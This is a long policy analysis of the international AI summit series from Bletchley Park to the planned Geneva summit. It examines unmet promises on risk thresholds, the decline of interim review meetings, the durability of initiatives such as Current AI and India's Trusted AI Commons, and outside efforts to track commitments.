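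The ministers' phrase, a model that could "meaningfully assist" someone with a biological weapon, is much harder to turn into a test. A tester first has to decide whether the person being helped is, say, a beginner or a trained biologist, and what that person could have done with only a search engine and a textbook. The British institute measures such differences with "human uplift studies". As in a medical trial, participants are split into groups, and some attempt a task with an AI model while others attempt it without one. Volunteers cannot be asked to build an actual weapon, so the task has to be a harmless substitute or a single step of the process.

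Suppose that 10 of 100 beginners complete the task without the model and 20 of 100 complete it with the model. The model doubles the success rate, but most beginners still fail. The Seoul text doesn't make clear whether this help is "meaningful".

Governments could try to avoid the word by starting from the harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ask what level of risk is acceptable. A risk threshold answers with a probability and a severity, while a capability threshold describes what a model can do and which safeguards are then adequate. Suppose governments decided that a model may cause at most one additional biological attack every thousand years, or 0.001 a year. The permitted rise in each attempt's chance of success would be:

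permitted rise = 0.001 ÷ number of attempts a year

The answer depends heavily on how many people try. In this invented example, the last column shows how large a study would need to be to detect the rise if the model doubled the chance of success, using the usual standards of a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect.

| Attempts worldwide | Permitted rise in chance of success | Participants needed in each group |
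|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 1 percentage point | About 2,300 |
| One a year | 0.1 percentage points | About 23,500 |
| Ten a year | 0.01 percentage points | About 235,000 |

Attempts are rare and secret, so experts could easily disagree about which row applies. No institute could run the larger studies, and even a perfect study would measure success at a substitute task. The ministers had also asked when risks would be severe without safeguards, so testers would need a version of the model with its safeguards removed, which usually only the company can provide.

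Better science would help with the measurements but could not determine the figure of 0.001. Members of the OECD's expert group said in November 2024 that the level of risk is an empirical matter, while the level that people should tolerate is a value judgement. Deciding how many attacks to tolerate is a job for governments, and it was the part of the work that researchers and companies were least able to do for them.

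### Why no proposal appeared

Technical difficulty better explains why the governments set no numerical thresholds than why they published no text. CFG pointed out that radiologists and food safety experts have set interim limits by consensus when data were scarce. At the Paris side event, some participants objected that AI was too new for thresholds like aviation's, and others replied that the nuclear industry had also been new when people there began discussing thresholds. A dozen companies faced the same scientific problems and still published frameworks, however vague their thresholds. The ministers had already named two dangerous abilities in two paragraphs agreed in Seoul, and officials could have expanded those paragraphs into a draft with the uncertain parts marked.

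France's priorities did not help. The summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recalls that France, Germany and Italy had already opposed binding European rules for general-purpose AI in late 2023 and argued for self-regulation, partly to help European companies such as Mistral compete. All three signed the promise in Seoul six months later.

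French officials did promise, in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, to work on "identifying and controlling the serious risks" of malicious use, and more than 20 states took part in the wider discussions on trust. The officials also planned to take stock of existing commitments, but only those made by companies. Bengio's Report and the company frameworks reached Paris despite France's lack of enthusiasm, because their authors could write them without France.

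The changes of government don't explain much, because of when they happened. Donelan's Conservative government lost power in July 2024, but the British institute was still working on thresholds that November. In January 2025, a minister in the new Labour government said it planned binding requirements for the most powerful models, building on the voluntary commitments from Seoul and Bletchley Park, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Donald Trump took office only three weeks before the Paris summit, when any proposals should have been nearly finished. His return probably made a threshold harder to adopt. Kraus suggests that foreign leaders who wanted to calm relations with Washington may have hesitated to push AI policies it disliked. But Trump's return cannot explain what happened in the eight months before it.

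The most convincing explanation is that nobody was in charge of the work. Bengio had a secretariat, and each company had only its own framework to write. Responsibility for the thresholds was shared among 28 signatories, any of whom could wait for the others. Britain came closest to taking charge, and the OECD collected useful evidence, but neither had a mandate to present a draft to the other governments. An office with that mandate could have published an imperfect draft and asked France for a short slot on the programme, and if the effort had still failed, the office would have had to explain why.

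### Thresholds after Paris

In their account of the side event, the British institute and the OECD wrote that discussions at the Paris summit had "started this urgent process". Under the Seoul timetable, proposals should have been ready by that summit. The open questions they listed included how to measure thresholds and what to do when a model crosses one, and they invited researchers to write to a dedicated address at the British technology department.

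The full survey results came out in August 2025, six months after the summit. Most experts wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and thought that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. They also agreed that a company should disclose when a model crosses a threshold, but disagreed about what else the company should do and how to justify a given threshold. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable, so support may be weaker than it looks.

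The survey gave governments a better starting point than they had in Seoul, but it was not a proposal. The OECD's expert group was already moving to other work. In November 2024 it had considered a project on "red lines" for AI in high-risk industries, but settled instead on scenarios of how AI might develop, where members thought they had more to offer.

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act imposes additional duties for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold chosen by public authorities. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the harm the model could do. Most of the surveyed experts opposed using computing power alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable. The EU's Code of Practice prescribes the form of risk thresholds, but companies still choose where to set them.

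Without a government standard, companies have converged to some extent on which dangers to watch. Participants in the Paris side event, including the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observed that developers often set thresholds for the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously. Some warned that this could be groupthink. The agreement is useful, but it does not establish what level of risk is unacceptable.

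Campaigners have taken up a stricter idea, the red line. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, links the Seoul statement to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 campaign whose signatories want clear and verifiable limits on universally unacceptable risks. In the OECD survey, a red line meant a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, much as treaties ban chemical weapons. Governments would not need to estimate a probability for each model, which removes much of the arithmetic above. They would still have to define the forbidden capability precisely enough to test for it, and persuade the countries with the leading companies to give it up.

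The New Delhi summit's declaration mentions none of the earlier summits, so it did not formally revive the Seoul promise. But participants discussed the European code as a possible model for international cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026). India's technology minister had also endorsed thresholds for dangerous capabilities in his foreword to Bengio's Report.

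Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the next two hosts, could return to the task without asking the other signatories to accept anything new. Switzerland's announcements about the dates, budget and leadership of the Geneva summit don't show whether it will.

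## Meetings held between summits

An intersessional meeting is an official meeting held between two main summits, where officials can check on earlier promises or plan the next summit. Early in the series they did both, though nobody seems to have brought ministers back together before Paris to review progress on the threshold proposals they had promised at Seoul. Since Paris, nearly all the official meetings have been about planning.

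### Seoul as an interim meeting

Participants at Bletchley Park wanted follow-up summits every six months to keep pace with the technology, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. South Korea was supposed to host a small summit before a full one in France.

By April 2024 the organisers had settled on two days of talks, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024). On 21 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, co-chaired a video meeting of leaders. Executives from a few AI companies joined to report on the safety promises their companies had made at Bletchley Park. The leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration and the plan for a network of institutes. Digital ministers met in person in Seoul the next day and issued the statement on severe risks. CSIS reported that the organisers used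 the Bletchley Park guest list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

GZERO Media's *Bletchley leaders gather in Seoul* described the Seoul meeting as a mini summit that many delegates would attend virtually. In late April, sceptics predicted a diminished and largely irrelevant sequel to Bletchley, and attendance and press coverage did fall.

Seoul came to count as a full summit mainly because of what participants agreed there. The company safety commitments, the plan for the Network and the ministers' promise on thresholds all date from those two days, so Seoul left later hosts more unfinished work than Bletchley Park had. The French delay also helped. France postponed its summit from November 2024 to February 2025, according to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI. That left fifteen months between Bletchley Park and Paris, and Seoul was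 the only leaders' meeting in the series during that time.

Later hosts counted Seoul as a full summit. Before Paris, the French presidency wrote of "the previous two Summits", and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications calls Geneva the fifth summit, which is correct only if Seoul was the second. Counting Seoul as a summit left the series without an interim meeting, and no later host has organised a similar one.

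### The San Francisco conference

The nearest thing to a replacement was a conference on company safety frameworks, which the British AI Safety Institute and GovAI organised as a "Road to France" event. It ran for a day and a half on 21 and 22 November 2024, according to the UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (2024). The British held it in San Francisco because the Network was holding its first meeting there the same week, as Computing reported in *UK to bring AI developers together in San Francisco*.

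The organisers presented the San Francisco conference as preparation for Paris, but PauseAI suggested that officials who cared about safety were disappointed with France's plans and wanted a safety summit of their own. There is no direct evidence for this, though the timing fits, since the organisers held the conference in the month when France had originally planned to host. Companies got an official session on their frameworks in San Francisco, which by Ó hÉigeartaigh's account they did not get in Paris.

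The conference was closed to the public. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, the organisers mainly wanted to invite employees who were putting the Seoul commitments into practice at the signatory companies, and then researchers in fields such as risk modelling. Guests had to pay their own expenses, although the department would consider helping a few researchers with travel costs.

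When the same person asked again, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology named 44 organisations whose researchers were on the list, and gave a capacity limit of 90 people. The organisations included METR and Apollo Research, which both test advanced models, as well as the EU's AI Office and the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the large AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also listed, which makes sense for a meeting about risk thresholds. None of the 44 was Chinese, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI had signed the commitments and so belonged to the main target audience. The department withheld individual names as personal data, so outsiders cannot tell which companies sent anyone.

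The organisers asked for written submissions beforehand. A company could send in its current framework, a draft or part of one, and get comments from competitors and researchers while there was still time to change it. The other topics in the AI Security Institute's call for submissions followed the Seoul text almost paragraph by paragraph, including how test results should feed into a risk assessment, how to prevent model theft, and which information companies should share only with governments. One topic was what help companies without a framework would need. A secretariat would have done much the same before a deadline, reminding people of it and finding out who was stuck.

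GovAI reported afterwards that companies had shared detailed updates on their frameworks, but the public got much less. The organisers had intended to publish lightly edited proceedings with most of the submissions, but no such volume seems to have appeared. The closest substitute is *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), a 38-page paper that summarises what companies, governments and researchers then thought a good framework should contain. It groups the emerging practices under identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance. The paper is not presented as a record of the conference, and it was submitted on 5 February 2025, five days before the Paris summit opened, which left a company still writing its framework almost no time to use it.

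The conference's effect is hard to determine. Several companies had published their first frameworks by the time the Paris summit opened eleven weeks later, and comments on a draft may well have helped them, but the deadline could also explain why they published. Companies that published nothing had the same deadline and, as signatories, were equally entitled to an invitation, so comparing the two groups doesn't separate the effect of the conference from that of the deadline.

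### Preparing for Paris

France ran a much larger process alongside this. Five thematic envoys worked under Bouverot, each with an international "contact group" of governments, companies, researchers and charities. More than 700 people took part from the summer of 2024, according to the French presidency's account, which IEU Monitoring (2025) reprinted. A steering committee representing about 40 countries and international institutions met five times to give the groups general direction.

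Other governments helped to lead the groups. Kroet (2025), in *France's artificial intelligence summit aims to put EU on the map*, reported that South Korea and the UK led the group on trust. They were the two previous hosts, and most of their unfinished business fell under that subject. Kroet also reported that India, the next host, led the governance group with Canada. However, the group's final statement, *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, came from an Indian and a French co-chair, Singh and Verdier. They wrote that 29 states had met with international organisations, technology companies and civil society groups for seven months to look for points of consensus and try to map the needs of AI governance.

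France gave these groups a different job, though they could have reviewed the Seoul promises. The Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a note from French officials to EU ministers, lists three possible main results for the summit: a platform to help countries build AI skills and capacity, work on environmentally sustainable AI, and clearer global governance. The officials wrote that the summit would build on Bletchley Park and Seoul. They did not mention company frameworks, risk thresholds or Bengio's Report, though all three were due within eleven weeks.

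In Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*, a member of the steering committee described regular consultations and open calls for ideas. Partners around the world held more than 100 "Road to the Summit" events, according to techUK (2025), a British trade association. Almost anyone could propose one, including museums and media companies, so it is hard to tell from the label what people did there. The San Francisco conference was unusual because its organisers built it around a commitment with a deadline.

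### Preparing for New Delhi

India used its twelve months to consult on an even larger scale. It set up seven working groups and chaired each with foreign co-chairs, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. A week before the summit, the Indian government's Press Information Bureau (2026) announced that more than 100 countries had taken part.

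The working groups met in at least six Indian cities in January 2026. They met in Guwahati on 5 January (Digital India, *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Guwahati*) and in Bengaluru on 20 January (Digital India, *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Bengaluru*), and also in Mumbai, Chennai, Hyderabad and Lucknow. These meetings all took place in the last six weeks before the summit, which is late for a review, because an official who learned in mid-January that a promise was in trouble could have done little about it by mid-February.

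The Lucknow meeting, on AI for economic growth and social good, is an example of the groups' work. Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Convenes Hybrid Working Group Meeting on AI for Economic Growth* (2026) reports that the organisers wanted participants to agree on the group's main themes and contribute to its planned products. They also wanted to present Indian uses of AI that other countries could copy. The public part opened with a speech about the coming summit and a conversation among the co-chairs. None of the stated aims concerned promises that governments or companies had made at an earlier summit.

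Indian officials collected more than 600 responses from citizens and consulted over 500 organisations, with brainstorming sessions as far away as Oslo and Tokyo, according to AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to Focus on Democratizing AI*. That article reported about 300 events before the summit. A later article, AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, put the number at more than 500, out of over 1,300 proposals.

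None of these events seems to have been a meeting of ministers comparable to the one in Seoul. The most prominent diplomatic event was probably one that the Indian and French missions held jointly at UN headquarters in New York on 16 December 2025. They called it "From Action to Impact", after the names of their two summits. But it was a "curtain raiser", at which an Indian minister of state announced the New Delhi summit, Jayaraman reported in *India and France Host United Nations Event to Set Stage*. Between Paris and New Delhi, the technical work continued outside the hosts' preparations, in the Network's meetings and in the two updates to Bengio's Report.

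### The road to Geneva

Switzerland has sixteen months between the previous summit and its own, the longest gap so far. In August 2026, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications published a plan for a series of "Road to Geneva" events in the months before the summit, intended to start discussions early. There will be meetings on particular themes and consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, and organisers can announce their own events on the summit's website. The plan includes neither a ministers' meeting nor a review of earlier promises.

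The Swiss have been more willing than the Indian hosts to acknowledge their predecessors. In New Delhi, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider named all four earlier summits and promised to build on their outcomes and avoid duplicating processes that already work (Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*). He also said Switzerland had not yet decided on the focus of its own summit. By August it had chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", which is broad enough to include or leave out almost any of the earlier summits' promises.

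The consultations could still serve as a review if, for example, Swiss officials invited the companies that signed the New Delhi pledges to report on their progress before the findings are due.

### More meetings, fewer reviews

| Interval | Approximate length | Main official meetings in between | Review of earlier promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park to Seoul | 7 months | No separate interim meeting | Company updates at Seoul itself |
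| Seoul to Paris | 9 months | San Francisco conference; French steering committee and contact groups | Company frameworks, in San Francisco |
| Paris to New Delhi | 12 months | Indian working groups; UN curtain raiser | None found |
| New Delhi to Geneva | 16 months | "Road to Geneva" events and consultations | None announced |

The gap before the New Delhi summit was a third longer than the one before Paris, but the number of affiliated preparatory events rose about fivefold. There were fewer meetings to check on earlier promises. The Indian working groups may have discussed such promises in private, but nothing in their published aims suggests that they did.

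If Seoul counts as the interim meeting it was meant to be, the main summits are about fifteen, twelve and sixteen months apart, so they have not become much rarer. The series has mostly lost the interim meeting, where leaders could question companies and ministers could take up unfinished work.

### From one host to the next

Most hosts have worked closely with the host of the next summit. Britain co-hosted Seoul and put two officials in charge of its preparations, including Henry de Zoete, who had led the British work on Bletchley Park. India co-chaired the Paris summit, and Abhishek Singh, the Indian co-chair of its governance group, later presented the plans for New Delhi at the Lucknow meeting as head of the government's IndiaAI Mission.

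Switzerland also began early, announcing its interest in hosting in June 2025, eight months before the New Delhi summit. By January 2026 officials had completed their preparations to organise a summit, in "close collaboration with India", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). They had also secured funding from the existing budget and outside contributions. The government did not explain what the collaboration involved.

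This sort of cooperation probably passes on a lot of practical knowledge, such as how to handle invitations and how long a declaration takes to negotiate. It has been much less useful for passing on obligations. India signed the ministers' promise at Seoul and co-chaired the summit where the proposals were due, so its officials must have known about the promise, but they still left it out in New Delhi. A new host has good reason to ask for help with logistics but little reason to ask which promises are overdue. The old host may not want to raise them either, especially if some are its own.

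In a January 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues recommended a "troika", in which the previous, current and next hosts plan together, as they already do in the G20 group of large economies. They also wanted governments to choose hosts two years ahead and agree on an agenda covering several summits. For the Paris summit, a troika would have brought together the governments that had collected the Seoul promises, France, which had to receive them, and the next host, which would take over whatever was left.

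France came fairly close to a troika without calling it one, because South Korea and Britain led the trust group and India co-chaired the summit. The thresholds still disappeared. A troika can remind a host of unfinished work, but under the memo's proposal each host would keep the final say over its summit's results. A troika would probably help most when a host is forgetful or short of staff, and do little to change the mind of a host with other priorities.

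### The case for a regular interim meeting

Velasco and colleagues also proposed bringing back the meeting between summits. Leaders would meet once a year, and a core group of countries would send ministers and technical experts to a smaller meeting in between. They would discuss the latest science, including an interim version of Bengio's Report, check progress on commitments and prepare material for the leaders. The host could hold the meeting in its own country, online or elsewhere.

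One argument for meeting between summits is that AI can change a great deal in sixteen months, so officials who meet only at summits will often be discussing last year's systems. Another is accountability, because participants who check a promise halfway to its deadline still have time to keep it. GovAI thought that six to nine months between full summits might make sense for similar reasons, but admitted that the pace was hard to maintain because the guests are so senior. A technical meeting largely avoids that difficulty, since it doesn't need a president or prime minister.

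The main objection is that officials already have too many meetings. In his speech, Schneider mentioned the UN's Internet Governance Forum, the AI for Good summit, UNESCO's forums on AI ethics and the work of the OECD, and the UN has since added its yearly Global Dialogue. Velasco and colleagues accept much of this objection and warn that frequent meetings shut out countries with few resources and need more support than an improvised series can provide. Meetings can also become repetitive if nobody has time to work between them. An interim meeting for a core group would ease the burden on everyone else, but it would divide the participants into insiders and outsiders.

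This is a good argument against another large summit, but a weaker one against a meeting like the San Francisco conference, which lasted a day and a half and took place beside a meeting that some of the guests were already attending. Most guests also paid their own way. A shortage of time doesn't fully explain why nobody reviewed the Seoul promises before New Delhi, since partners held more than 500 other events in that period. The bigger obstacle is probably political, because a host that calls a review has to ask powerful companies and governments why they are late, a few months before it wants them to appear at its summit.

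The midpoint between the New Delhi and Geneva summits passed in October 2026. Switzerland could still attach a short review to another meeting, such as the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, but participants would then have only about a month to finish overdue work before Geneva.

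## Initiatives started at Paris and New Delhi

France and India mostly started their own projects, though a host can take over the work behind earlier promises without reviewing those promises. They launched a well-funded non-profit, observatories on energy and jobs, and many voluntary platforms, charters and playbooks.

### Old products and new ones

The Paris declaration, in the copy from the Council of the European Union, lists three new projects: a platform for "public interest" AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on AI and jobs. Its only reference to the products of earlier summits is a line noting the voluntary commitments made there. It does not mention Bengio's Report or the network of institutes.

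The New Delhi Declaration, on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs, lists nine new items, none of which comes from an earlier summit. The total is ten if the guidance note for one of the platforms counts separately.

| Declaration | New initiatives | References to an earlier summit's products |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 2025 | 3 | 1 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 9 | 0 |

These counts are rough, since a playbook and an international network each count as one item.

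India worked on the same subjects as France even where it did not continue the French projects. France wanted observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and a year later India produced principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development. France welcomed an energy observatory, and India wrote principles and a playbook on efficient AI. Both hosts also wanted to give more countries access to AI tools and data, and each created its own initiatives to do so. India had co-chaired the Paris summit, so its officials knew about the French projects.

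A host with different priorities from earlier hosts will need some new projects. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, that earlier summits dealt mainly with building advanced models safely, while India wanted to get existing AI to people whom technology had served badly. This difference in priorities doesn't explain why India's work on jobs and energy had no stated link to French projects on the same subjects.

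### Current AI

Current AI, the French platform for public interest AI, opened on the second day of the Paris summit. Its initial funding was $400 million, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). The core partners were the French government, Google, Salesforce, three American foundations (Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern) and AI Collaborative, an organisation led by Current AI's founder, Martin Tisné. The MacArthur Foundation gives the funding target as $2.5 billion over five years.

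Current AI is meant to widen access to useful data, support open tools and develop ways to audit AI systems. Tisné told Fortune (2025) that the market could still move towards either a few companies with closed models or open models that anyone can build on.

Nine countries joined Current AI as partners at its launch, including Switzerland, which will host the next summit. India was not on Current AI's list, although Computer Weekly named it among the backers.

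Descriptions of Current AI's legal form vary. Fortune called it a foundation, and Current AI's own press release called it a partnership and an investment. According to his biography at the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank, Tisné founded it as an association in February 2025 and chairs its board. In France, a registered association is a non-profit that can hold money, sign contracts and employ people in its own name. That form would suit Current AI, but these descriptions don't show where it is registered.

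The organisation made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after its launch. They totalled $3.2 million and went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. The funded projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages and offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory.

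The grants amount to 0.8% of the founding sum. Current AI's total spending is higher because it has other costs. Public reports do not show how much of the committed money its funders have paid in.

Fundraising also looks slow. The Next Web put total commitments at just over $400 million in July 2026, about the same as at the launch. To reach $2.5 billion by early 2030, Current AI would need to raise nearly $600 million a year from that point. The chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, denied that $3.2 million was too little to matter, saying that scale "is not always the measure". This is fair for a project in a small language, where a modest dataset can make a large difference. But Bdeir also wants a free public alternative to the big companies' AI, comparable to the World Wide Web, which would require scale.

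Current AI has more to show in products than in grants:

- **Suno Sutra** is a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI developed it with the Indian government's language unit and made the design open for others to build on.
- **Alpha Chat** is an open-source chatbot that ten organisations, including Hugging Face and Mozilla, assembled in seven weeks. Current AI launched it in Geneva in July 2026.
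- **The Gap Map** is an index of open-source AI. The first version describes 421 products from 228 organisations, according to Willison (2026), in *Open Source AI Gap Map*, and about 24,400 further items still await research. Willison, a programmer, was most enthusiastic about the underlying data, which anyone can reuse.

The Indian device is the most interesting of these for the summit series because an Indian government office worked with Current AI even though India's declaration does not mention it. The collaboration needed a partner with money and a product to build.

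The French government committed €100 million to Current AI, but France will elect a successor to Emmanuel Macron in spring 2027, shortly before the Geneva summit. A new president could refuse to add to that sum, and perhaps withhold any part not yet paid. The other funders would still give Current AI a financial base that few summit projects have.

### Observatories on energy and work

The Paris declaration assigned France's energy observatory to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy and already had staff who collected electricity data. The agency launched the observatory in April 2025, two months after the summit, alongside its report *Energy and AI*. The observatory publishes data on the electricity that data centres use and examples of AI in the energy industry. The agency has reason to continue this work whoever hosts the next AI summit, because its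 member governments need electricity forecasts.

France also launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union. Computer Weekly treated the coalition and Current AI as the two major launches in Paris. Joining a coalition takes less effort than running an observatory, so the coalition's membership list is weak evidence of work done.

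The network of observatories on jobs was much less definite. In the declaration, governments proposed the network to share knowledge about AI's effects on the labour market and to help anticipate what AI would mean for workplaces, training and education. They did not say which institution would coordinate it, who would pay for it or when it would report. Existing national observatories may well have exchanged findings since, but there is no well-known joint report that policymakers could use.

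Both kinds of observatory appeared in the same declaration, so they had the same signatories and host. The main difference was that only one had an institution ready to do the work.

### India's platforms and charters

Four of the nine items in the New Delhi Declaration are platforms or networks that someone has to run after the summit. The other five are a charter, two sets of principles and two playbooks. These texts can be useful without staff, but they leave no obvious work once they are published.

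The Trusted AI Commons has the clearest arrangements. It is a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems, including benchmarks, methods for finding weaknesses and ways to reduce bias. According to *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Indian think tank CPPR, India hosts a small secretariat and a steering group is supposed to meet twice a year. Contributors supply the tools voluntarily. The commentary does not identify a separate budget, so India presumably pays for the secretariat. If the steering group has kept to its schedule, it should have met at least once by December 2026.

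CPPR gives the example of a government that wants to check whether an AI system it is buying treats people fairly. Officials in Nigeria or Tanzania could take a ready-made benchmark from the Commons rather than design one. This would help a country without its own testing institute. CPPR also warns that the Commons may remain just a repository if nobody audits the systems that governments use.

By February 2026, twenty-two countries and UNICEF had endorsed the Commons. The countries included the UK, Canada, France, Japan and Singapore, which all belong to the network of AI safety institutes. The network had already built and tested similar tools. The United States is also a member of the network but did not endorse the Commons. The declaration does not connect the Commons with the network's tools, so the institutes' staff would have to do that themselves.

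The Commons is also some evidence that India did not abandon safety. Singh and colleagues point out that the word "safety" does not appear in the declaration, although the working group behind the Commons was called "Safe and Trusted AI". The group's co-chair, the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, discussed its work on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, which presented the interview as a correction to the claim that India had stopped addressing frontier risks. The Commons does contain safety tools, but a government cannot use a tool for checking bias in a welfare system to find out whether a frontier model can evade human control. The declaration does not mention such risks.

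The Global AI Impact Commons collects successful uses of AI so that other countries can copy them. A health ministry might, for instance, learn how another country uses AI to read X-rays. The platform has its own website, but the declaration names neither an operator nor a funder. In April 2026, the Carnegie Endowment questioned whether the Commons would help countries learn from each other or join a "growing catalogue of well-intentioned but underutilized multilateral initiatives".

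The declaration gives even less detail about the other two platforms. One is a network of scientific institutions that would pool their AI research capabilities. The other, which is unnamed, would let countries exchange lessons on using AI for social empowerment. It probably overlaps with the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, a separate summit document that 20 countries and UNICEF endorsed.

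The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is meant to widen access to basic resources such as computing power, data and models. It is voluntary and non-binding, so it does not oblige a country with many AI chips to share any. CPPR counts 22 countries as signatories, while Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations. The second count may be higher because it includes organisations or because more signatories joined later.

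Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, but only 20 to 25 endorsed each of the separate documents on particular projects for which there is a count. CPPR sees an advantage in this "opt-in" approach, because countries could take part without agreeing on a single binding text. The approach also left about three quarters of the declaration's endorsers with no visible responsibility for any given project.

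| Initiative | Owner | Money | Next date | Documented output by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | Its own board and chief executive | Over $400 million committed | Funding target for 2030 | Grants, a device, a chatbot and an index |
| Energy observatory | IEA | IEA resources | None set at the summit | Online data since April 2025 |
| Observatories on jobs | None named | None announced | None | None found |
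| Trusted AI Commons | Secretariat hosted by India | No separate budget announced | Steering group twice a year | Framework and guidance note |
| Global AI Impact Commons | None named in the declaration | None announced | None | Website |
| Network of science institutions | None named in the declaration | None announced | None | None found |
| Platform for social empowerment | None named in the declaration | None announced | None | None found |
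| Charter on AI resources | None | None announced | None | Published text |
| Principles and playbooks | None | None announced | None | Published texts |

### Why legal existence matters

An organisation with its own legal existence can open a bank account, hire people and sign contracts. Its board has to keep making decisions after the summit, and someone is responsible if money goes missing. Current AI is such an organisation, so it can continue even if Swiss officials never mention it. A project that exists only in a declaration has none of these powers or duties. It depends on officials who may soon have other work and whom no contract obliges to continue.

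A project can continue without being a legal entity if a permanent institution adopts it, as the IEA did with the energy observatory. The Trusted AI Commons similarly depends on the Indian government. That is safer than having no owner, but India could close the secretariat or let it decline once the summit is no longer a national priority.

Because Current AI is independent, it does not have to report to the Geneva summit, and its board could decide to concentrate on chatbots and neglect the auditing work it promised in Paris. The Swiss could invite Bdeir to speak but could not require Current AI to account for its spending. Current AI will probably outlast most of the other Paris projects, but it does little to connect one summit to the next, because nothing it makes is due at a later summit.

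Requiring a small legal body to report to each new host would preserve some of that link. Neither France nor India seems to have asked for this when it set up its projects.

### Outsiders who keep the record

With so many separate projects, even finding out what governments have promised takes work. A week after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, promised in *Building Momentum* to track progress on past and future commitments from the whole series. It said people must be able to state "exactly where we stand on implementation".

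It also promised regular video calls from spring 2026, in which its partners would prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. It planned to discuss past achievements and future work with a wider group at two meetings that year, the AI for Good summit and the UN's Global Dialogue.

Partnership on AI has followed up on a summit before. After Paris, it decided that policymakers lacked a clear account of good AI assurance, meaning the checks that show whether a system can be trusted. It worked with outside groups for a year, then published *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* in New Delhi. The report covers assurance in general and does not record who has kept which summit promise. The organisation set no date for the first edition of its tracker, so that edition is not overdue.

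The organisation also has a conflict of interest, because its partners include companies whose promises it would assess. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton gave a keynote at its New Delhi event, and a Google DeepMind employee sat on the panel. These ties might help it get answers from companies, but they also make it important to publish the criteria for every verdict, especially since earlier trackers of the company safety frameworks produced different totals because their definitions differed.

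A tracker without access to governments can keep copies of texts, list due dates and check whether promised documents have appeared, but it can't monitor much of what happens inside ministries or organisations.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they need insiders for |
|---|---|---|
| Government risk thresholds, due at Paris | Whether governments published a proposal | Whether officials wrote a private draft, and who opposed it |
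| Current AI's $2.5 billion target | Announced commitments and grants | How much money has arrived |
| Trusted AI Commons | Which tools are available | Whether the steering group met, and which governments use the tools |
| Company findings on AI use, due at Geneva | Whether each company published any | Whether the findings fairly represent its users |

Vague wording is a problem even for a tracker with good access. In the New Delhi Declaration, governments only acknowledge the nine new items and set no due dates for them. A tracker could report that the Global AI Impact Commons had gained no new examples in a year, but it could not report that any government had broken a promise, because none had promised to add any.

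Carnegie India's essays, written within two months of the New Delhi summit, list the outputs its host announced. Tracking those outputs means returning to each one at intervals to check what has changed. That takes staff time for years, and funders are least likely to support the work once a summit is out of the news.

If Swiss officials joined Partnership on AI's calls, they could make up for some of its lack of access by explaining why a project had stalled or asking its owner for an update before the Geneva summit. A tracker can only recommend that the host put an overdue promise on the programme.

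## Whether such devices can replace a permanent body

An outside tracker can show that a summit promise is overdue, but nobody in the summit series is responsible for acting on that, as someone in a permanent body would be. Whether the summits need such a body depends on how much of its work deadlines and well-run projects can do. Two memos by Velasco and her colleagues at Oxford, the most detailed work on the question, provide arguments for both sides.

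### The case for managing without one

In their January 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues called the summits a "forcing function", because companies and governments finish work when they know others will soon expect to see it. They also thought the summits had strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies. A team that wants to publish a risk policy has a better chance of persuading its managers if the chief executive is about to meet ministers who have asked for one.

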